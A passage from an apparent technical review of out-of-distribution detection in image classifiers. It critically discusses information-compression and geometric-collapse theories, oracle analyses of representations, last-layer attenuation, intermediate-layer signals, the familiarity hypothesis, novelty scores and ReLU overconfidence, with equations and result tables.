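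The loss doesn't favour this odd encoder over one that ignores $x_2$ everywhere, and real networks are unlikely to learn it because of how they extrapolate. For example, a linear encoder that gives $x_2$ no weight between 0 and 1 gives it none at 50 either. Yang and colleagues attribute the removal of domain features to the optimisation alone and say that architecture and training settings don't matter. For values never seen in training, however, their argument depends on an assumption about the architecture.

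They extend the theorem to partial compression with Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a hidden label from limited information. For an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs, if the features carry $I$ bits about which source an input came from, the error rate $e$ of any guess satisfies

$$-e \log_2 e - (1 - e) \log_2 (1 - e) \ge 1 - I$$

If the features carry 0.1 bits of information about the source, at least 31% of guesses are wrong. But $I$ here is measured over the mixture of both sources, and the theorem covers only the training distribution, so it does not bound $I$. Fano's inequality also lets us conclude from good detection that the features carry information about the source, but not from poor detection that they lack it, since the score may use that information badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments do not show $I(x_d; z)$ to be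 zero.

### Whether real networks compress

Ordinary cross-entropy training encourages the representation $z$ to keep information about the label, but has no term that penalises $I(x; z)$, the information $z$ keeps about the input $x$. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that networks compress anyway. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), they suggested that a network first takes in information about its inputs and then, over a much longer phase, discards what it doesn't need for the label. *To Compress or Not to Compress* describes the later evidence as inconsistent.

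Saxe et al. (2018) repeated the original experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and found that the second phase depended on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. With tanh, which flattens at both ends, measured information about the input rose and then fell. With ReLU, which is common in image classifiers and flattens only on one side, it kept rising.

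Part of the explanation is how the information is measured. In a network without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and its features is generally infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort the activations into bins. As the weights of a tanh network grow, most activations end up near −1 or 1, in one of the two outermost bins, so the measured information falls.

Later experiments did find compression under other conditions. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, observed it without saturating activations. The amount varied a lot with the random starting weights, and L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, increased it significantly. Both findings fit the two-input example. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained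 375 networks with binary activations, which avoid the problem of infinite information, and often saw compression late in training.

Detection depends most on whether training removes information about features that are irrelevant to the label. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Total information about the input showed no compression, but information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. These inputs varied during training, however, so any weight on them added noise to the output and increased the loss, which led training to reduce those weights. If an input is always zero during training, its weight has no effect on the prediction loss, so only weight decay shrinks it.

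Image classifiers only partly suppress features that are irrelevant to their labels, even when those features vary. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify them by one of the three. A linear classifier could identify the other two features from the networks' upper layers less accurately than from an untrained network, but still better than chance.

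A broader comparison suggests that training has a modest effect on how much a layer loses overall. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of the variance in each convolutional layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. In 10 of 13 networks, the trained layers preserved less on average than the same layers with random weights. The average difference ranged from 10 percentage points less to 4 points more, and was 0.3 points less for ResNet-50. The amount a layer had to compress its input predicted its loss much better than training did. Because this measure counts all variation in the input, a network could lose one domain feature completely and still show a small average difference.

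### The geometric version

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem in terms of directions in the representation, which are easier to measure than mutual information. Training on a single domain concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the other directions for both ID and OOD inputs. The paper calls this effect domain-sensitivity collapse.

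Evidence of information compression isn't evidence for this claim. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of compression in around 500 networks, with noise added to make the mutual information finite. Networks with tighter class clusters tended to retain more information about the input, but in some training set-ups the relationship reversed.

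The geometric argument starts by splitting the covariance matrix of the training features into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how the class means spread around the overall mean, and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how features spread around their own class mean. Two class means lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so with $C$ classes $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ covers at most $C - 1$ directions, which form the class subspace. In neural collapse, all features of a class converge on one point and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ shrinks to zero. The training features then vary only within the class subspace, although the full feature space may have perhaps 2,048 dimensions.

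The effective rank measures how many directions the features really use. If $q_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

Variance divided equally among five directions gives an effective rank of 5. A split of 90% and 10% between two directions gives about 1.4.

Yang and colleagues explain why training would lead here using a linear model, which is a higher-dimensional version of the two-input example. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Under weight decay, responding to anything perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty on the encoder's weights without improving classification. The best encoder therefore responds only to $a$, and a shift perpendicular to $a$ leaves the features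 unchanged.

Their distance-failure theorem has two conditions. The first is that the features have little energy outside the class subspace, meaning that the average squared length of the part outside it is at most $\tau^2$. The theorem states this for ID inputs, but the proof needs it for OOD inputs as well. The second is that ID and OOD features differ by no more than about $\varepsilon$ inside the subspace. The theorem then limits the difference between the nearest-neighbour scores $S$ of the two groups:

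$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average amount the scores of one group would have to move to match those of the other.

Detection can still succeed when $W_1$ is small. Suppose all ID features sit on a single point, and all OOD features lie 0.1 away from it in a direction outside the class subspace. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0 for ID inputs and 0.1 for OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 1 despite the small gap. Detection depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the ID scores. The example also violates the stated bound, since the gap of 0.1 exceeds $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2 = 0.04$. The $\tau^2$ term is right for squared distances, but for plain distances the first step of the proof gives a term proportional to $\tau$.

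Mahalanobis distance may miss such a case, even though it magnifies directions in which the training features hardly vary. Yang and colleagues point out that practical versions add a small constant $\gamma$ to the variance in every direction to keep the calculation stable, which caps the magnification at $1/\gamma$. The gap of 0.1 then contributes $0.01/\gamma$ to the squared distance. That is 1 if $\gamma$ is 0.01, which is easy to miss, and 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.0001. Yang and colleagues don't rule out that other scoring rules could recover the signal.

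Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy are also limited because they depend on the features only through the logits. In a well-trained classifier, the last layer's weight vectors lie mostly in the class subspace, so a feature change outside it barely affects the logits. The corresponding bound multiplies $\tau$ by a number $\eta$ that measures how sensitive the logits remain to such changes. If $\eta$ is close to zero, even a large difference outside the class subspace has almost no effect on either score.

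The results fit this prediction. Yang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID pictures wrongly flagged when 95% of OOD pictures are detected. For ResNet-50 networks tested on pictures from other domains, this share averaged 51% for MSP and 53% for energy, compared with 35% for nearest-neighbour distance and 26% for Mahalanobis distance.

### An audit of eight datasets

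Yang and colleagues measured the geometry of ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset to use as OOD inputs from the same domain.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Effective rank / classes | Share of variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 1% |
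| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 3% |
| Food (dishes) | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Tissue (kidney cells) | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7% |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 7% |
| Garbage (waste) | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 77% |
| Rock (rock samples) | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 90% |

In six of the eight, the effective rank is between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. Yoga fits less well than its ratio suggests because most of the variance in its features is within classes, even though the features vary along few directions.

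Rock and Garbage serve as controls. Pictures of the same class vary widely in both, and Yang and colleagues argue that a network cannot remove this variation without losing cues it needs for classification. For Rock, another possible explanation is that training did not progress enough to compress the features. Rock is the smallest dataset, with about 1,500 training pictures before the withheld classes are removed, and its classifier reached only 67% accuracy.

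The audit also includes no multi-domain dataset such as CIFAR-10. Neural collapse pushes the effective rank of any classifier's features towards the number of classes, so the six low values confirm that the features collapsed, but not that single-domain training caused the collapse.

Effective rank is also a poor guide to which datasets are hard. Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, for the same type of network and with OOD pictures from other domains, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 44% on Rock but only 4% on Tissue, one of the six collapsed datasets. If collapse were the main obstacle, Rock should have been the easier of the two. Apparently, OOD inputs can also be hard to detect when the ID features are widely spread.

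The most telling measurement is the energy outside the class subspace, which was higher on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 28 of 30 splits of the six collapsed datasets and in all 10 splits of Rock and Garbage. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, but it fits poorly with their theorem, which needs the energy to be small for both groups. Complete erasure would have left no consistent difference, so the counts suggest that training weakened the signal without removing it. They don't show how large the difference was or how much the two groups overlapped.

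The total-variation bound supports this reading for at least one dataset. On Colon, Yang and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 13% of tissue slides when it caught 95% of texture photographs. The total-variation distance between the two sets of features must therefore be at least 0.95 − 0.13 = 0.82. MSP, computed from the same type of network, flagged 96% of the slides. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of the surviving signal may come from that earlier training, much as $x_2$ stays visible through the starting value of $w_2$.

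Neither version of the collapse argument applies to new classes from the same domain, which are even harder to detect. Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 70% for the withheld classes across the eight datasets. A new type of rock shares its domain features with the familiar types, so preserving those features perfectly would not help detect it.

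## Whether the missing signal is absent or only hard to find

A classifier of granite, marble and slate can fail to flag a piece of sandstone as unfamiliar for three reasons. The encoder may give sandstone the same features as granite, in which case no score computed from those features can tell them apart. The features may differ, but only along a few directions out of thousands, which nobody could pick out without having seen sandstone. Or the difference may be easy to see in the features, but the last layer or the formula for the detection score gives it almost no weight.

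AUROC can be low in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. If the ID and OOD features coincide, a different encoder is needed. If they differ in unknown directions, the detector needs some knowledge of the OOD data. If the score ignores a difference between them, a better score is enough. To tell the cases apart, researchers train an oracle detector on features from both ID and OOD inputs. This detector is useless in deployment, where the OOD inputs are unknown, but if it succeeds, the features must contain the signal.

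### Garrepalli's two oracles

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, used one oracle for a detector's scoring and another for its representation. For the scoring oracle, he took an encoder trained only on known classes and trained a random forest, a vote among 1,000 decision trees, to distinguish known from novel classes by the encoder's features. For the representation oracle, he trained the encoder on both known and novel classes, then trained a forest on the new features.

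The networks were ResNet-34s. For CIFAR-10 he treated six classes as known and four as novel, and for CIFAR-100 the split was 80 and 20. He also trained hybrid networks, whose features had to support a reconstruction of the picture as well as its classification. Among the practical scores he tried, the maximum logit did best on all four of the networks below. The AUROCs were:

| Encoder trained on | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
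|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Known classes | Oracle | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
| Known and novel classes | Oracle | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.809 | 0.845 |

On CIFAR-10, the forest's AUROC on the ordinary features was 0.129 higher than the maximum logit's, and training the encoder on the novel classes added another 0.082. Garrepalli concluded that both scoring and representation need improvement. Scoring offered the larger gain, but he took the low oracle results on CIFAR-100 as a sign that representations lose more as the number of known classes grows.

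Weak networks may also explain much of the error in the CIFAR-100 column. These networks classified only about 56% of pictures from known classes correctly. Training the encoder on the novel classes lowered the error by only 0.020, to 0.191. A better network might well beat both oracles.

Dietterich, Garrepalli's adviser, had presented the results earlier in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (2021). He asked why a classifier's features hold any of this information, since a classifier should discard whatever doesn't help it classify. He wondered whether it was luck, because the gradients vanish as the loss approaches zero and training may stall before the features become fully specialised. He also warned that the hybrid networks' balance between classification and reconstruction had been tuned on labelled test data, which inflates their scores.

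### Directions nobody can choose in advance

A gap between an oracle and a practical score could mean that the useful directions are unknown or that the score is badly designed. Li and colleagues tried to measure the part due to unknown directions. They took four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and split the error of Mahalanobis distance into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Maha}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{PCA}})$$

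Each $A$ is an AUROC. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD features and tested on held-out ones, and Li and colleagues attribute its error to indistinguishable features. $A_{\text{PCA}}$ is the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance using only the leading principal components, the directions along which the combined ID and OOD features vary most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best against each OOD set. The gain over using all the features measures how much irrelevant features hurt detection. For example, if the AUROC were 0.75 for Mahalanobis distance on all the features, 0.86 with the best components and 0.90 for the oracle, the error of 0.25 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant ones and 0.04 from other causes.

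Choosing the components this way raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant directions make OOD inputs harder to detect because Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all directions. Suppose the features of a single class vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and OOD features differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. A detector that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.995. With $d$ directions, the shift still adds 16 to the average squared distance, but variation in the other directions raises the standard deviation of ID inputs' squared distances to $\sqrt{2d}$. With 32 directions, this standard deviation is 8 and the AUROC falls to about 0.88. With 2,048 directions, it is 64 and the AUROC falls to about 0.57.

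The 10-point figure probably overstates how much depends on seeing OOD data. Principal components are the directions of greatest variation, which need not be the ones that best separate ID from OOD. Some of the gain may come from dropping minor directions, which a designer could do with ID data alone.

Better evidence comes from testing one OOD set's components on other OOD sets. ImageNet-OOD is a set of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the smaller transformer, the 32 leading components for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, but they made Mahalanobis distance markedly worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's wildlife pictures. Li and colleagues also tried relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, two scores that use ID data to discount irrelevant directions. On the transformers, these gave little or no improvement over the plain distance.

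A small experiment by Li and colleagues leaves it less clear whether the signal is absent or only hard to find. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the features' first two principal components, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, and they concluded that the network had never learned what separates the two. That is plausible, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and dogs could differ from cats along directions that the plot leaves out. In CIFAR-10 features, Garrepalli's forests detected a good deal of signal that practical scores had missed, so only an oracle detector could settle whether the dogs' features really coincide with the cats'.

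The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data without labels. Against ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle for this model still had an error of over 5% (an AUROC below 0.95). The best of six practical scores performed worse than the oracle at every model size, and using OOD data to choose components recovered much of the difference.

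### How much error is irreducible

The oracle is a linear classifier, which need not be the best possible detector for the features. Another detection method can therefore have a lower error, although Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and write that no method can lower it. Suppose a representation has one feature, which is −1 for one known class, 1 for another equally common class and 0 for every OOD input. A linear oracle's score can only rise or fall with the feature, so it ranks half of the ID inputs above the OOD inputs and half below, for an AUROC of 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean, which requires no OOD inputs to compute, is 0 for every ID input and 1 for every OOD input, so its AUROC is 1.

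The best possible detector for a set of features uses the likelihood ratio between the two feature distributions, which nobody knows. Oracles give only one-sided evidence about it. The total variation distance $t$ between the feature distributions limits the AUROC of every score, just as it limits FPR@95:

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

If an oracle has an AUROC of 0.95, $t$ is therefore at least 0.68. We can infer nothing about $t$ from an AUROC of 0.5, because $t$ can still be 1, as in the example with one feature.

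Non-linear oracles don't necessarily reach the limit either. Dietterich remarked that the information in Garrepalli's features was not easily available to linear models, so a forest might extract more of it. But Garrepalli also trained a second kind of forest to identify the known class as well as recognise novelty. On the same hybrid CIFAR-10 features, the two forests had AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.851, so at least one of them was far from the limit.

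An oracle can also make the signal look more useful than it is. One trained on texture photographs may learn their typical lighting or resolution, which doesn't help it recognize other kinds of unfamiliar input. Errors in the test sets can make the signal look less useful. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that about 20% of the Textures pictures overlap with ImageNet's classes, and an oracle may be marked wrong for treating such pictures as familiar.

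The error of just over 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, then, comes from one linear detector. The best possible detector using the same features might have an error anywhere from zero to about 5%. Even that minimum error would apply only to the features of one layer.

### What the last layer suppresses

The last layer computes each class's logit by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the products, so a feature whose weight is close to zero hardly affects the result. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose that these small weights help the classifier by reducing the effect of features that matter only to other classes, but also hide signs that an input is unfamiliar. They call this the attenuation hypothesis.

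Suppose a class has weights (2, 0.01) and its training pictures have features of about (3, 0.2). A new input has features (3, 6). With no offset, the logit is 6 + 0.002 = 6.002 for a typical training picture and 6 + 0.06 = 6.06 for the new input. Judged by its logit, the new input seems slightly more familiar than a real member of the class, even though its second feature is 30 times larger than usual. If that feature were 300, it would add 3 to the logit, and this unfamiliar value would make the classifier more confident.

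This loss differs from the collapse onto the class subspace. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature has a large weight for at least one class, so a feature with little weight for one class may be essential to another. Scores that use all the logits might therefore recover some of the information missing from the top logit.

Their own score, COSTARR, joins the features and the products for the predicted class into one long vector. It measures the angle between this vector and the average vector for that class, and multiplies the resulting similarity by a rescaled version of the top logit. To test the hypothesis, Rabinowitz and colleagues removed ingredients one at a time. They measured the share of known inputs that a system both accepts and labels correctly, averaged over all rates of accepting unknown inputs, so higher is better. The unknown inputs here are from NINCO, a set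 built to contain no ImageNet classes:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Features and products, no logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The full score does best on all three networks. On ResNet-50, the features do far better than the products, as the hypothesis predicts. However, these reduced versions also choose the class label by similarity, and wrong labels lower the result. That may be much of the reason the products reach only 0.365, since MSP reaches 0.664 on the same network using sums of the same products.

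On the two larger networks, the features beat the products by only 0.001 and 0.002, while the products beat MSP by 0.018 and 0.047. This suggests that most of the gain comes from comparing the products one by one with their usual pattern before the last layer adds them up. The small weights seem to matter much less.

A cleaner way to test the last layer is to replace it and leave the encoder unchanged. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) does this with features from DINOv3-Huge, another large pretrained transformer, and always uses MSP as the score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, FPR@95 was 3.2% for an ordinary last layer trained with cross-entropy and 0.8% for the proposed Bayesian one, which was also slightly more accurate. The features were identical, so the ordinary layer must have failed to use part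 of the signal in them. This was the largest difference among the dataset pairs tested, and the task was already easy for the ordinary layer.

Many convolutional networks also lose information just before the last layer, where they reduce each feature's small grid of values to its average. The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both become 1, although their maxima are 1 and 4. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) took a statistic of each grid, such as its average or maximum, capped extreme values, and multiplied the energy score by the sum over all features. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this cut the average FPR@95 from 36% to 25% with averages and to 17% with maxima, so averaging had removed useful information.

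On ImageNet, by contrast, the signal was still present in the representation, but the energy score did not capture it. With a ResNet-50, FPR@95 fell from 57% to 28% with the averages and to 30% with the maxima, and the averages are the same features that the last layer receives.

### Signal in earlier layers

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the total variation bound, ID and OOD inputs can never be further apart in a later layer than in an earlier one. In principle, earlier layers therefore hold at least as much signal as the last. A practical score may still fail to extract it, because early features also contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

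Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed an energy score from every hidden layer and used the OOD data to pick the best layer. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using that layer instead of the logits raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90 on near OOD and from 0.91 to 0.96 on far OOD. The gains were larger for covariate shifts, such as foggy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, where the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.97.

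Without OOD data, nobody knows which layer to use. In some of the best layers, OOD inputs get lower energy than ID inputs, so the score has to be reversed. Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid the choice by combining the energies of all layers. Their best combination on near OOD, a nearest-neighbour score, had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the logits. A combination based on Mahalanobis distance beat the logits on digits, house numbers and textures but fell to 0.67 on near OOD. Like the useful directions, the useful layers are present in the network but hard to identify in advance.

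Other researchers disagree about how useful a single earlier layer is. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) describes intermediate layers as equally rich in information for detection and reports gains from combining them. Hassan and colleagues found more overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in earlier layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of pretrained model and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, but hardly changed supervised transformers. However, the test fed intermediate features to a final layer designed for the network's last features, so a poor result may mean only that this layer could not use them.

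Studies of classification under distribution shift avoid that problem by training a new classifier on each layer's features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) does so with a few labelled examples from the shifted data, and reports that intermediate layers generally supported better accuracy than the last one across six datasets. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the shift between pretraining data and new data as the main reason deeper layers of vision transformers do worse. These experiments measure how well features support new labels, so they give only indirect evidence about detection.

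Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that needs no OOD data to choose its layers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each feature vector with a few active units, on several layers of an ImageNet classifier. The detector scores an input by comparing its active units with the average pattern for the predicted class and averaging the similarity over the layers. With a vision transformer, adding intermediate layers to the final one raised the AUROC on every OOD dataset. Textures and corrupted pictures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO's new objects were easiest to detect in the final layer.

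The method's improvement over existing detectors was also larger on textures than on the near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard. Its AUROC on textures was 0.953, compared with 0.925 for the best alternative. On NINCO it was 0.873, compared with 0.872, and on SSB-Hard it tied with relative Mahalanobis distance at 0.726.

In one of Guglielmo and Masana's larger near-OOD gains, using a transformer's best hidden layer raised the average AUROC on two near-OOD sets from 0.63 to 0.74. Karmacharya and colleagues obtained an average of 0.79 for the same type of transformer on the same two sets by applying plain Mahalanobis distance to the final features. In that case, the last layer's features already contained the signal, but the energy score was a poor way to detect it.

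## What confidence scores respond to

A low MSP, maximum logit or energy score is usually taken as a sign of uncertainty. That may be uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, called label uncertainty, or about whether it belongs to any known class. Out-of-distribution detection requires a measure of the second kind.

### Two kinds of doubt

Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on ID pictures whose correct label is ambiguous. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mug on a desk. The researchers used human annotations to identify these pictures and found that several logit-based scores were much lower for them than for other ImageNet pictures. The scores distinguished the ambiguous pictures from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

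The energy score should in principle work on crowded pictures, because a second strong logit raises it, as in the earlier example with logits (5, 5, 0). But these pictures may often show each object small or partly hidden, so that no logit is strong.

OOD inputs can also have low label uncertainty. On the "Striped" pictures in the Textures set, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as chance, and a ResNet-50 labelled many of them with high confidence. A small network trained only to tell automobiles from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

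Those examples were hand-picked, so Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD sets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. They conclude that most OOD inputs go undetected because the models' predictions on them are not uncertain.

The figure doesn't quite show that. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so these scores do contain some signal. The threshold also depends on the least certain 5% of ID pictures, many of which may be ambiguous. If that puts the threshold at an MSP of 0.3, an OOD picture with an MSP of 0.35 is accepted as ID even though the classifier is very unsure about it. A high FPR@95 can therefore come from either failure.

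A language example is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on SNLI, which consists of sentences from image captions. FPR@95 was 95% or 96% for all four scores, which is chance level. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a model that can still answer correctly should have low label uncertainty.

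### Missing familiar features

Logit-based scores often detect unfamiliar inputs, even if they measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. One possible explanation, proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), is that a novel object lowers the largest logit mainly because it lacks the features of known classes. The network would then not need a feature that responds to what is new about the object.

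Suppose a network computes its "cat" logit from three features, each with a weight of 2, that respond to whiskers, pointed ears and fur. A typical cat activates each feature at 1 and gets a logit of 6. An airplane activates none and gets 0, even though the network has no feature for wings. A fox also activates each feature at 1, so it gets 6 too.

Weak features affect the other scores too. If every feature shrinks by half and the offsets are zero, logits of (8, 2, 0) become (4, 1, 0). MSP falls from 0.997 to 0.936, and the log-sum-exp falls from 8.00 to 4.07. Weak features therefore increase label uncertainty, which would explain why measures of label uncertainty are often useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

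The simplest evidence comes from counting active features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Pictures of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for pictures of novel classes. Pictures of novel classes also had fewer active features at all other thresholds except the very lowest.

The missing features could respond to the background rather than the object. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the outline of each object marked. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains, and kept seven others, including cats and buses, as novel. They added training pictures from ImageNet for the known classes. They then replaced the object in each picture of a known class with a heavily blurred copy, left the background unchanged, and recorded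 how each feature changed.

A presence feature becomes less active when the object is blurred, and an absence feature becomes more active. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for a class, which gives four types. For each novel picture, Dietterich and Guyer compared what each type contributed to the top logit with its average contribution for known pictures of that class. The last column of this table gives the results for the novel picture with the lowest maximum logit:

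| Feature type | Activity when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the total reduction. If novel objects had instead activated features that count against the predicted class, there would have been a large negative presence effect.

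Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature doesn't change the loss, so a weight's sign alone may not show whether the feature favours a class over the others. Dietterich and Guyer point out that small starting weights and weight decay kept each feature's weights centred on zero across the classes, so a negative weight lowers a class's score relative to the others.

The pattern held across all 857 novel pictures, not just the extreme example of the fox. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit. These features were more active in the novel pictures that looked most familiar by this score than in an average known picture. Like the fox, the objects in those pictures passed as familiar because they had plenty of what the classifier was trained to find.

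A picture that shows a dog next to an unknown object should also pass as familiar, because the dog supplies all the familiar features. Conversely, a known object can be mistaken for a novel one when something hides it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in PASCAL pictures, the maximum logit's AUROC for separating known from novel pictures fell from 0.671 to 0.540.

Their prediction that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. They expected this because the maximum logit uses only the features that matter to each class, and in their CIFAR-10 test it did score higher, 0.883 to 0.597. But Karmacharya and colleagues' near-OOD results suggest that on transformers, Mahalanobis distance can do far better than a logit-based score. Garrepalli's oracles also detected signal that the maximum logit missed. The hypothesis explains logit-based scores well,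 but the features may contain other signs of novelty.

### Scoring novelty directly

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure the presence of new features as well as the absence of familiar ones. They worked on anomaly detection, where the training data usually contains a single normal class. Their familiarity score was the distance from an input's features to the two nearest training examples. They added a novelty score that measured how much of the input the encoder did not account for.

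The novelty score relies on B-cos networks, a design in which the network's whole computation for a given input $x$ reduces to one linear map, $\theta(x)$. Training pushes this map to line up with the parts of the input that produce a strong output. The score is

$$s_{\text{novel}}(x) = 1 - \cos \angle(\theta(x), x)$$

If $x$ is (3, 4) and $\theta(x)$ is (3, 0), the second component of $x$ is missing from $\theta(x)$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6, so the novelty score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the vectors point the same way, the score is 0.

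The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the next best method. A harder test paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it. Adding the novelty score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs, where the anomalies were wolves, but made no difference for airplanes, cats or trucks. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors on three benchmarks, but they chose the thresholds using the anomalies themselves. The method reached 0.893 on small local defects, well below the 0.991 of PatchCore, which compares pictures patch by patch.

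To use the method, one still needs some knowledge of the kind of anomaly to be detected. Sivaprasad and Fritz computed novelty from the pixels for local defects, from a middle layer for far anomalies, and from the last layers for near ones.

### Confidence far from the training data

Novel objects tend to produce weak features, but other inputs can produce very strong ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input by a large enough factor makes a ReLU network assign one class a confidence close to 100%.

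A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs its input unchanged. For inputs that activate the same units, the whole network is a linear function plus an offset, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. The ray therefore crosses finitely many regions and, beyond some point, stays in one for good. From there on the logits are

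$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

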